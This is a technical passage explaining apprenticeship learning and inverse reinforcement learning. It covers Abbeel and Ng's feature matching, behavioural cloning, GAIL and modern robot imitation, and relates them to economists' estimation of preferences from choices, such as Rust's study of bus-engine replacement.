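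Economists usually get a single answer by fixing the reward of one action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to fixing any weighted average of the rewards in each state, for example by requiring that they average to zero. Exactly one reward then fits the behaviour. The method estimates the choice probabilities with an ordinary classifier, then uses regression to find the potential that shapes the log-probability reward into one with the required average. In the rat's maze, fixing the worth of both turns at zero would give hypothesis 1, and fixing the worth of both rooms at zero would give hypothesis 2, although the rat's behaviour in the original maze supports both equally.

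## Learning a task from an expert without recovering the expert's reward

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method is the standard example of apprenticeship learning that does not depend on finding the expert's reward. It includes an IRL step, but its guarantee covers only the apprentice's performance under the expert's reward.

### Matching the expert's totals

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that an engineer can measure. In driving, one feature might be whether the car is in the middle lane, and another whether it has just hit something. If φ(s) is the list of k feature values in state s, each between 0 and 1, and w* is the list of the expert's weights, then the reward is R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The engineer knows the features and the dynamics but not the weights.

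Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of a policy:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w*·φ(sₜ) ] = w*·E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w*·μ(π)

The list μ(π) contains the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. We can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over enough of her recorded runs, without knowing her reward.

If an apprentice has the same feature expectations as the expert, it obtains the same value whatever the weights are. A near match is almost as good, and the proof is short. Assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which only fixes the scale of the reward. Suppose the distance between the two lists of totals, ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖, is at most ε. Then for every admissible w,

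|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the product of two lists by the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most the sum of their absolute values. The expert's real weights are among the admissible ones, so the apprentice loses at most ε under them.

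It remains to find a policy with matching totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does so in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Call the margin t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use these weights as the reward and have a reinforcement learning program compute the best policy for it.
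5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2, the IRL step, resembles Ng and Russell's maximum-margin program, except that it compares the expert with the complete policies found so far. It is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert's totals, and the other contains the totals of all the policies found so far. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler "projection" version that doesn't need a support vector machine solver.

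When the search stops, at least one collected policy scores no more than ε below the expert under any admissible weights. This includes her real weights, but the algorithm does not identify which policy comes that close under them. The engineer can examine at most k + 1 of the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the program can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals within ε of the expert's.

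The commuter who takes the motorway on 59% of evenings is a small example. Let the features be a clear motorway, a jam and the back road, leaving out getting home because it is the same on either route. Always taking the motorway gives totals of 0.72, 0.18 and 0, and always taking the back road gives 0, 0 and 0.9. Her own totals are 0.425, 0.106 and 0.369. If the algorithm starts from the back road, the weights that favour her most are proportional to her totals minus that policy's, which is 0.425, 0.106 and −0.531. The best policy under these weights is always to take the motorway. Her totals lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, so no weights make her policy better than both, and the search stops. The mixture that matches her takes the motorway with probability 0.59 and has the same value as her policy, 4.71. But the weights that led to it give a jam a positive reward,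 while her own reward for a jam is −10.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)ε)² × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

and that, to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / ((1 − γ)ε)² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations. The number of states appears in neither formula, so a larger environment does not by itself require more demonstrations. If the expert's reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the chosen features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest part left over.

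The second bound is much higher than the number of demonstrations Abbeel and Ng needed in their experiments. If the permitted loss is 5% of the largest possible total reward, so that (1 − γ)ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 77,000 demonstrations for 15 features and 95% confidence.

### A grid and five ways of driving

The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. The agent could try to move in any of four directions, but 30% of its attempts resulted in a random move. About one region in ten carried a reward, and each region had its own feature. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three others that copied the expert directly. One repeated whatever the expert had done in the same cell and moved at random in cells where it had never seen her. The other two learned how often she chose each direction in each region. One chose directions with the same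 frequencies, and the other always chose her most common direction in that region.

The new method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, whereas the cell-by-cell copier needed far more. The two region-based copiers initially beat the cell-by-cell copier but never reached the expert's level, because a good route often requires different moves within one region. The comparison favours the new method because its features matched the regions that carried rewards and the program was given the dynamics. The new method had to estimate only 64 totals from the demonstrations, while the cell-by-cell copier needed a demonstration of the right action in each of 16,384 cells.

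In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a busy motorway in five styles, for two minutes each. The car was faster than all the others and could not slow down, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. Fifteen features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers looked through the resulting policies and picked one. The chosen policies reproduced all five styles, including the dangerous ones.

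| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, apprentice | Learned weight on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.2340 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.1056 |
| Drive beside the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.1079 |
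| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0094 |

The last row shows why these weights are not the demonstrator's motives. The demonstrator was supposed to ignore other cars, so the right weight on collisions would be zero. The learned weight is small but positive, which would mean, if it were a preference, that the driver slightly liked collisions. The explanation is the same as for the commuter and her jams. In each round, the weights point from the nearest mixture of earlier policies towards the demonstrator's totals. A positive weight on collisions means that the demonstrator hit cars more often than that mixture did, and it corrects the difference by rewarding collisions when the next policy is chosen.

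The weights for the careful driver in the first row are similarly odd. In that style, driving off the road ranks last on either side, but the learned weight was −0.0439 for the left verge and only −0.0035 for the right. The demonstrator had spent 6.6% of the time on the right verge and none on the left.

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, and many do. The driver who hunted cars and the driver who ignored them spent the same share of time in collision, but the hunter's weight on collisions is eleven times as large. The weights can therefore suggest a hypothesis about a driver, but the guarantee covers only the policy.

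### Imitation, and an apprentice that does better

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argues in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the method is imitation, even though it uses reinforcement learning. In his view, the "reward" in step 2 is a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the apprentices, and step 4 searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's. He concludes that the apprentice can never outperform the expert and will copy every quirk of hers that a weighted sum of the features can detect.

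Both consequences follow from matching totals. The inequality that limits how much worse the apprentice can do than the expert also limits how much better it can do. If the expert spends a tenth of her time on the verge out of carelessness, the algorithm has to reproduce that habit, because some admissible weights would make the verge valuable and the guarantee has to hold for those too. One small exception is that individual policies in the collection may be better than the expert even though their mixture is not. For the commuter, "always take the motorway" is such a policy, but an engineer can pick it out only if they already know what counts as better.

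Christiano also describes a case where imitation fails outright. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game, and the program cannot learn how. Collecting a star then perfectly distinguishes the human from the program, so the classifier rewards it. A program trained on this reward may try to collect stars, fail, and finish with few points, although it could have scored as well as the human. Abbeel and Ng rule this out by assuming that the reinforcement learner can find the best policy for any weights. Christiano proposes that the human look at what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars and demonstrate again.

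An apprentice can outperform the expert if the engineer supplies some knowledge of the reward. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game between the apprentice, who chooses a policy, and an opponent, who chooses the weights. The apprentice looks for the policy that does best relative to the expert under the worst weights the opponent can choose:

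v* = max over π of min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ]

Here π may be a mixture of policies, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same whichever side moves first, so we can assume the opponent fixes the weights first. The apprentice can then choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive, because that policy is better under any weights the opponent chooses.

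Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's, and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy does badly relative to the expert. The final apprentice picks one of these policies at random, with equal probability. The number of rounds grows only with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

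Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied both the speed and the collision rate. The new method drove just as fast but had only 0.5 collisions a second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior too, while the new method drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

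The improvement depends on knowing the sign of every feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. Syed and Schapire defined the features so that more is always better, for example by scoring the absence of a collision. An engineer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is a loss on the other, so the opponent puts all the weight on the loss, v* falls to zero, and the apprentice goes back to copying the expert.

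The better driving also reveals nothing about the expert. When Syed and Schapire ran their method with no expert, the apprentice drove at medium speed without collisions, just as it had after watching the bad expert, so that expert's demonstrations had made no visible difference. The apprentice's driving is also an improvement only under the engineer's assumptions. If the bad expert really did value collisions, the apprentice performed terribly by that expert's own reward.

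### Copying actions and accumulating errors

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which treats each recorded state and action as a training example and fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. It needs no reward, model of the dynamics, simulator or reinforcement learning.

The classic weakness of behavioral cloning is that errors accumulate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a clone with error rate ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. One wrong action can take the clone to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes further mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a clone that errs with probability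 ε at each step until its first error, and then errs at every later step. If ε is 0.001, the clone spends on average 4.9 steps of a 100-step task in error and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task, nearly four times as many for twice the length.

More recordings of good behaviour may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program on a human player's laps to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program, the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away and never showed what to do right next to one.

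Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner act, ask the expert what she would have done in the states it reached, add her answers to the data and train again. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. If the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake, the number of mistakes under DAgger grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The method requires an expert who is available during training and can say what she would do in situations she would never have got into.

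Later theory is more favourable to plain cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even one that may question the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) adds assumptions and studies clones that minimise logarithmic loss, which penalises a low predicted probability for the action the expert took. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in a given state, her policy is among the candidates, and the clone uses the same rule at every time step. The regret then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, and not at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Under these conditions, questioning the expert brings no general improvement. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled in this way, regret did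 not grow with the length of the task. For experts who vary their actions, quadratic growth is still possible. Foster and colleagues also think that instability in cloning and benefits from questioning the expert probably arise in practice, for reasons that the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture.

Abbeel and Ng's method avoids the problem in a different way. It runs each policy, in the environment or in a model of it, and compares the policy's feature totals over whole runs with the expert's. If a policy drifts off the road, its totals differ from the expert's and the algorithm corrects it. However, the method has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem in every round.

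### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who wants a policy should have to learn a reward first. They began by working out what policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward. Their answer uses the *occupancy measure*, which gives the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. This is the same as a list of feature expectations with one feature for each state-action pair.

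If IRL can choose any reward, with no penalty for complicated ones, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The reward enforces this match by rising for state-action pairs that the apprentice chooses too rarely and falling for those it chooses too often. In optimisation terms, the rewards are the dual variables of the matching problem. Restricting the reward to weighted sums of a few features gives versions of Abbeel and Ng's method and of Syed and Schapire's, which match only the totals of those features. These methods can handle large problems, but they may fail to imitate the expert if the features leave out something that matters.

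An exact match is also impractical, because the demonstrations cover only a tiny part of a large environment and the apprentice would have to avoid everything they leave out. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the reward with a neural network D that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the apprentice rather than the expert. Training alternates between improving D at distinguishing the apprentice's behaviour from the demonstrations and adjusting the apprentice's policy by reinforcement learning to reduce log D(s, a). The second step moves the apprentice towards behaviour that D classifies as the expert's. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

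The method does not produce a useful reward. When the apprentice matches the expert perfectly, the best possible D is ½ for everything they do, because nothing distinguishes them. The cost is then the same everywhere, so, like the all-zero reward, it could not train a second apprentice. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs the policy.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. The experts were programs trained on a known cost, so Ho and Ermon could measure each apprentice's performance on that same cost. On the harder tasks, the new method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. It equalled the expert on the humanoid task, where behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. The two methods that matched only a few totals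 did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Cloning was the better choice on one task, reaching for a target, because it needed fewer demonstrations.

The apprentice needed fewer demonstrations but more practice. It needed about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from the true cost function. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a physical robot it means wear, breakages and long hours of supervision.

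### How robots learn from demonstrations now

Most current robot learning from demonstrations is behavioural cloning on a much larger scale. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), it learns about images and language from pretraining on internet data, and learns to move from behavioural cloning on robot demonstrations. The usual training objective, described in *RL²-VLA* (2026), maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, often in short sequences called chunks, and has no reward term.

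The main change since the early clones is how models represent actions. People do the same task in different ways, and a model that predicts the average may do something nobody would do. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cup that can be grasped by the handle or the rim, but perhaps not halfway between them. Many current models therefore generate actions much as image generators produce pictures, by turning random noise into a plausible movement. Different starting noise can lead to different grasps, though training does not guarantee that the model will produce every demonstrated strategy. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) traces this approach from diffusion models, which remove the noise in many small steps, to flow matching, which needs fewer steps and which the paper calls the new state of the art.

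According to *dVLA-RL* (2026), accumulating errors still limit how often a robot trained by cloning alone can succeed, which is why researchers now add reinforcement learning after cloning. The rewards for this second stage rarely come from IRL. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) lists the main sources as success or failure signals from a simulator and scores from additional models. In a system described by Gao and colleagues, sixteen two-armed robots practised real tasks, with corrections from people and a label of success or failure at the end of each attempt. After four hours, the system scored an average of 0.95 over eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for further training on demonstrations alone. The comparison covers the whole procedure, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the reward.

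A label of success or failure is much easier to supply than a full reward function, but it omits many details, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup. The robot learns these from the demonstrations, and engineers sometimes penalise it for departing too far from the cloned policy while it practises. Engineers can use the cloned policy and the label to achieve much of what IRL was supposed to achieve in apprenticeship learning, without a hypothesis about what the demonstrator values.

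Some researchers still try to infer rewards within this newer framework. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) looks for a reward in the kind of policy that now dominates robot imitation, and *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) is another attempt at IRL.

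## Estimating economic preferences from choices over time

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little. An economist who wants to predict the effect of a lower tax therefore has almost no past examples to learn from. She can instead estimate how much Danes value a newer car and how much they mind paying for it, then compute what people with those preferences would do at prices they have never faced.

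*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) estimates preferences from nearly 39 million observations of car ownership from one period to the next. Its model also calculates used-car prices, because a lower tax on new cars changes what people will pay for old ones. In the simulations, Denmark could collect more total tax by lowering the tax on new cars. If it also raised the tax on fuel, the population as a whole would be better off, more people would own cars, the cars would be newer, and driving and carbon dioxide emissions would fall. The model fits data from the existing tax system well, but that doesn't confirm its predictions about a new tax, which depend on getting the preferences right.

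The method belongs to *dynamic discrete choice*, the branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices by forward-looking people or firms. "Discrete" means that they choose from a list of options, such as keeping a car or selling it. Economists use the inferred reward for counterfactual prediction, as with the Danish tax, and to measure welfare, which is how much better or worse off a change would leave people. A purely statistical summary of behaviour, which economists call a reduced-form model, can predict the effect of a tax that has varied enough in the past. But it contains no preferences, so it can't measure welfare, and it is little help with a change that has no close precedent. Rawat and Rust compare reduced-form models to imitation learning, which also summarises behaviour without explaining it.

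Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economics as an "inference culture", whose task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", whose task is to act in it. Economists who estimate preferences get the optimal policy as a by-product, whereas engineers set out to produce the policy itself.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

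The classic study in this field, Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), is about the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Old engines cost more to run and were more likely to break down with passengers on board, but a replacement cost about $8,000. Operations researchers start from costs like these and calculate the best time to replace. Rust instead inferred the costs from Zurcher's decisions, and called this the "inverse" problem 13 years before Ng and Russell published their algorithms.

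Zurcher supplied records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. On average he replaced an engine after more than five years and 200,000 miles. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest buses, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions, only 60 of which were replacements.

The state in this model is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The reward is minus the cost. Replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage, while keeping it costs more as mileage rises. This running cost includes fuel, maintenance and whatever Zurcher thought the company lost in goodwill when a bus broke down. Rust had no separate data on breakdowns, so he could estimate only the total.

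If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. But Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust concluded that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the records left out, and that the model had to include them. He rejected the explanation that Zurcher followed the rule but made random errors, because it would inconsistently combine a theory in which Zurcher made the best decisions with a statistical analysis in which he often didn't.

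### The softmax rule from hidden reasons

In Rust's model, each option has an extra payoff each month that Zurcher sees and the analyst does not. Economists call these payoffs *shocks*. The shock for keeping an engine is very negative if a part has just failed, and positive if the driver reports that the bus is running smoothly. The shock for replacing it is negative if every service bay is full. Zurcher always takes the option with the higher total payoff, but an analyst who can't see the shocks can only give the probability of each choice.

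These probabilities depend on how the shocks are distributed. Rust assumed that the shocks are independent of one another and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve where the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Subtracting the distribution's mean, about 0.577, from every shock makes the average shock zero and does not affect any choice. He also assumed that, given the mileage, this month's shocks do not help predict next month's. He called this a strong assumption, and it fails if, for example, an engine that runs badly in March still runs badly in April.

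The softmax rule follows in a few steps. Write Qₐ for the value of action a without its shock. The agent chooses a when Qₐ plus its shock exceeds the total for every other action. If the total for a equals x, the probability that another action b falls below it is exp(−e^(−(x − Q_b))). Multiplying these probabilities for all the other actions, then by the probability density of a's own total at x, and adding up over every possible x gives

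P(a | s) = ∫ e^(−(x − Qₐ)) exp(−e⁻ˣ S) dx, where S = Σ e^(Q_b) over all actions b

Substituting u = e⁻ˣ turns this into the integral of e^(Qₐ) e^(−uS) over all positive u, which equals e^(Qₐ)/S, the softmax rule with β = 1.

The same calculation gives the value of being in a state before the shocks are known. The probability that every total is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ S), which is a Gumbel distribution moved to the right by log S. So with shocks that average zero, the best total is on average log S. Writing out the Q-values gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

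V(s) = log Σₐ exp( R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

The ordinary version, for an agent without shocks, uses the largest term instead of the logarithm of the sum. The soft value is always somewhat higher. If two actions are each worth 0, the state is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the agent will see both shocks before choosing and can take the better one. The equation has exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting with any guess for V, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

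### Nested fixed-point estimation

Rust's estimation method is called the *nested fixed-point* algorithm, because it solves the soft Bellman equation inside a search for the best-fitting reward:

1. Estimate the dynamics from the records. In a month, a bus stayed within the same 5,000-mile step 35% of the time, moved up one step 64% of the time and moved up two steps 1% of the time.
2. Guess the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage.
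3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for this guess.
4. Use the softmax rule to calculate how probable Zurcher's recorded decisions would be.
5. Change the guess to make them more probable and return to step 3. Stop when no change helps.

On an IBM PC, steps 3 and 4 took about four minutes per guess. A final round then adjusted the costs and the dynamics together.

Rust chose the discount factor rather than estimating it. He compared a forward-looking Zurcher, with γ = 0.9999 a month, to a myopic one with γ = 0, who replaces an engine only if that pays off within the month. The estimates are in units set by the spread of the shocks, since doubling every reward and every shock would leave all choices unchanged. They can be converted into dollars using Zurcher's figure of $8,062 for the average replacement cost.

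| Estimate for all 104 buses | Forward-looking | Myopic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement cost, in units of the shocks | 9.76 | 7.31 |
| Dollars per unit | $826 | $1,104 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | $2.17 | $78 |
| Log-likelihood (higher is a better fit) | −6,055.3 | −6,061.6 |

An engine with 200,000 miles costs about $87 a month more to run than a new one under the forward-looking estimate, and about $3,100 more under the myopic one. The myopic estimate is higher because only a large immediate saving could persuade a man who ignores the future to spend $8,000. The same decisions therefore imply extra running costs that differ by a factor of 36, depending on how much he is assumed to care about the future.

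The forward-looking model fits better. If Zurcher were myopic, a gap in fit this large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 samples. However, this test treats all the buses alike, and Rust's checks showed that the newer and older ones had different costs. When he tested them separately, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was 3% for the newer buses and 5% for the older ones, which is much weaker evidence. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, replicated the estimates and tests after correcting discrepancies in the data, and found nearly the same probabilities.

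The separate estimates help explain why Zurcher replaced engines 57,600 miles earlier in the newer buses, even though each replacement cost about a quarter more. In the forward-looking model, monthly running costs rise by about $3.90 for every 5,000 miles in the newer buses, compared with $1.70 in the older ones. Rust could not establish the exact shape of the rise, because the data did not reject any of the formulas he tried, including a straight line and a square root.

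### The two-step method of Hotz and Miller

Solving the soft Bellman equation for every guess becomes slow when there are many states. With the fast method that economists usually use, a problem with ten times as many states takes about a thousand times as much computation. Rawat and Rust describe a way to avoid solving the equation repeatedly, which Hotz and Miller found in 1993. The observed agent has already solved the problem, so the analyst can use the agent's choice frequencies instead of solving it again.

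The choice frequencies also reveal the average size of the hidden shocks. When an agent chooses action a in state s, the shock for that action averages −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of the choice. If Zurcher replaces engines at some mileage in only 1% of months, he must have had a good reason in those months, and the shock in favour of replacing averages 4.6. For a choice he makes 99% of the time, the shock averages only 0.01 because he needs almost no special reason to make it.

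For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, the procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the choice probabilities in each state from the observed frequencies, and estimate the dynamics.
2. For each state and action, calculate the discounted total of each feature that the agent will accumulate if it takes that action and then behaves as observed. Calculate the discounted total of its future shocks in the same way.
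3. The value of each action is the weighted sum of its feature totals plus its shock total. Find the weights for which the softmax rule best fits the choices.

Step 2 requires solving a set of linear equations only once, and step 3 is a standard regression. The feature totals are the same kind of quantity as Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, which they used as a target for the apprentice to match, with the weights as a by-product. Here the regression uses the totals as explanatory variables in order to estimate the weights.

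The method is less precise than Rust's because errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the weights. In the bus data, 60 replacements spread over 90 mileage steps would give very rough frequencies. To correct for this, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed in 2002 to calculate new choice probabilities from the estimated weights and repeat the procedure. If the estimates stop changing, they match those Rust's method would give for the same choice data.

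### The same formulas from maximum entropy

Machine-learning researchers derived the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation without assuming hidden payoffs. They started from a problem in Abbeel and Ng's method, where many different policies can have the same feature totals as the expert. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these policies, on the principle that a model should not assume any regularity that the data don't require. The standard measure of randomness is *entropy*, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action in a state and highest if all actions are equally likely.

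Their method, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, solves the following problem:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ)) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = μ_E

Here φ is the list of features and μ_E is the expert's feature totals. "Causal" means that only the randomness of the agent's own choices counts. A 2008 version measured the randomness of whole trajectories, including randomness from the environment. Rawat and Rust note that this made the modelled agent seek risk.

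The standard way to solve such a problem is to remove the constraint and give each feature a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent then maximises the discounted total of w·φ + H, where w is the list of prices. These prices act as the weights of a reward function. In a single state where the actions have values Qₐ, the agent chooses probabilities qₐ to maximise

Σ qₐQₐ − Σ qₐ log qₐ

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so Qₐ − log qₐ must be the same for every action. The probabilities are therefore proportional to e^(Qₐ), which is the softmax rule. Substituting these probabilities into the expression gives log Σ e^(Qₐ), the same state value as in Rust's model, and the soft Bellman equation follows.

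To find the weights, the program starts with a guess, solves the soft Bellman equation, and calculates the feature totals of the resulting policy. It then raises the weight of each feature on which the expert has the higher total, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match. Rawat and Rust point out that the gap between the totals is also the slope of the likelihood, so the totals match at the weights that make the expert's choices most probable. An economist fitting the same features by maximum likelihood would get the same weights.

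### What the randomness means

The two accounts predict the same behaviour, so we have to choose between them on grounds other than the data. This choice matters once someone uses the reward to decide whether people would be better off.

An order to replace every engine at a fixed mileage would harm Zurcher if he had good reasons for his exceptions, because he could no longer respond to a failed part or a full garage. At a mileage where keeping and replacing have the same average value, the freedom to choose is then worth log 2 = 0.69 units in that month, or about $570 by the forward-looking estimate. If his exceptions were mistakes, this freedom is worth nothing at that mileage, and the order saves money at other mileages. The order can therefore help or harm him under the same softmax probabilities.

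The entropy term can also be read in other ways. Taken literally, it means that people enjoy varying their actions, but Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why they would. They mention Matějka and McKay's alternative, in which entropy represents the effort of finding out which option is best, but that result covers only one-off choices. Ramachandran and Amir's method treats variation in people's actions as error. It applies the softmax rule to ordinary Q-values, which leave out the benefit of responding to future shocks, so it can infer a different reward from the same data.

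The reward can also absorb influences that have nothing to do with preferences. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review travel models that share the soft Bellman equation, and warn that a flexible reward can pick up the effects of recording errors, congestion and unavailable options. They add that a reward that reproduces present traffic may still mispredict the effect of a toll or a road closure. A referee of the bus study raised the related concern that a shortage of service bays could delay work on several buses at once. Rust thought the effect was minor. But if the garage had been full for years, the model would have made the manager look content with old engines, and it would have failed to predict what he would do with a bigger garage.

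An engineer can often ignore these questions so long as the trained machine performs well. Rawat and Rust list this difference in aims among several between the fields. Economists want accurate inference so that they can evaluate changes that have not happened, while IRL researchers mostly want to automate complicated behaviour such as driving. Economists attribute the randomness of choices to hidden payoffs, and IRL researchers attribute it to entropy. To solve their models, economists mostly use exact methods that suit small models, while IRL researchers use the approximate, trial-and-error methods of reinforcement learning, which can handle very large ones.

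### Assuming that one action's reward is known

Under the softmax rule, behaviour in one environment fits many rewards that differ by potential-based shaping. Economists usually settle on one by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, often zero for doing nothing or leaving the market. With a₀ for this action, the rules above give

V(s) = R(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

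Everything except V is now known or measurable, so there is one linear equation for each unknown value. Once the values are known, the rewards of all the other actions follow from the choice probabilities.

Rust also made such assumptions. His model assumes that replacement costs the same at every mileage, and it sets the running cost of a new engine to zero because choices reveal only how costs change with mileage. If high-mileage engines had fetched less as scrap, replacing them would have cost more, and the estimated running costs would have been wrong.

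A false assumption about the known action doesn't show up as a poor fit. Take a shopkeeper who decides each year whether to stay open or close for good. Staying open earns her 2.1 a year, and closing earns 20 from the sale of the premises, both in units of the shocks. With γ = 0.9, she closes with a probability of 11% each year. An economist who doesn't know about the sale assumes that closing pays nothing. The formula then gives a profit of only 0.1 a year for staying open, which is her true 2.1 minus the 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 she loses by delaying the sale a year. The model still predicts the 11% exactly, even though it has both her yearly profit and the value of closing wrong.

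The economist's model still correctly predicts some effects, such as how a yearly grant to open shops would change closures. But it would be wrong about a law under which the city seizes 5% of open shops each year without compensation. The model predicts that voluntary closures would rise from 11% to 16% a year. They would actually rise to 58%, because every year that the shopkeeper stays open she risks losing premises worth 20, which the economist's model leaves out.

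### Readers who can stop reading

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, analysed 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that releases serial fiction one episode at a time. A reader who finishes an episode can pay for the next one, wait until it becomes free, or quit. The option to quit serves as the known action in this study.

Lee and colleagues used adversarial IRL, a relative of Ho and Ermon's imitation method. Both methods train a network to distinguish real behaviour from simulated behaviour, but in adversarial IRL the network has one part for the immediate reward and another for the value of what lies ahead. If the reward depends on the action, value can shift between the two parts, and the method can't distinguish a reader who paid for an episode because it was good from one who paid to reach the episodes after it. Lee and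 colleagues resolved this by assuming that a reader who quits gets zero from then on. The formula above then reduces to V(s) = −log π(quit | s), so the quitting rate directly measures the value of being at that point in the story. The value is 2.3 where 10% of readers quit and 4.6 where only 1% do.

Their state includes the text of the chapters, which is far too large to represent with Rust's 90 steps. The estimates show two main groups of readers, one that pays and one that waits, who together account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In simulations of other pricing schemes, giving away some episodes could increase later purchases by the same reader. Rawat and Rust report that this is because free access helps readers who are willing to pay get through the weaker episodes. The best episodes to charge for are the most gripping ones.

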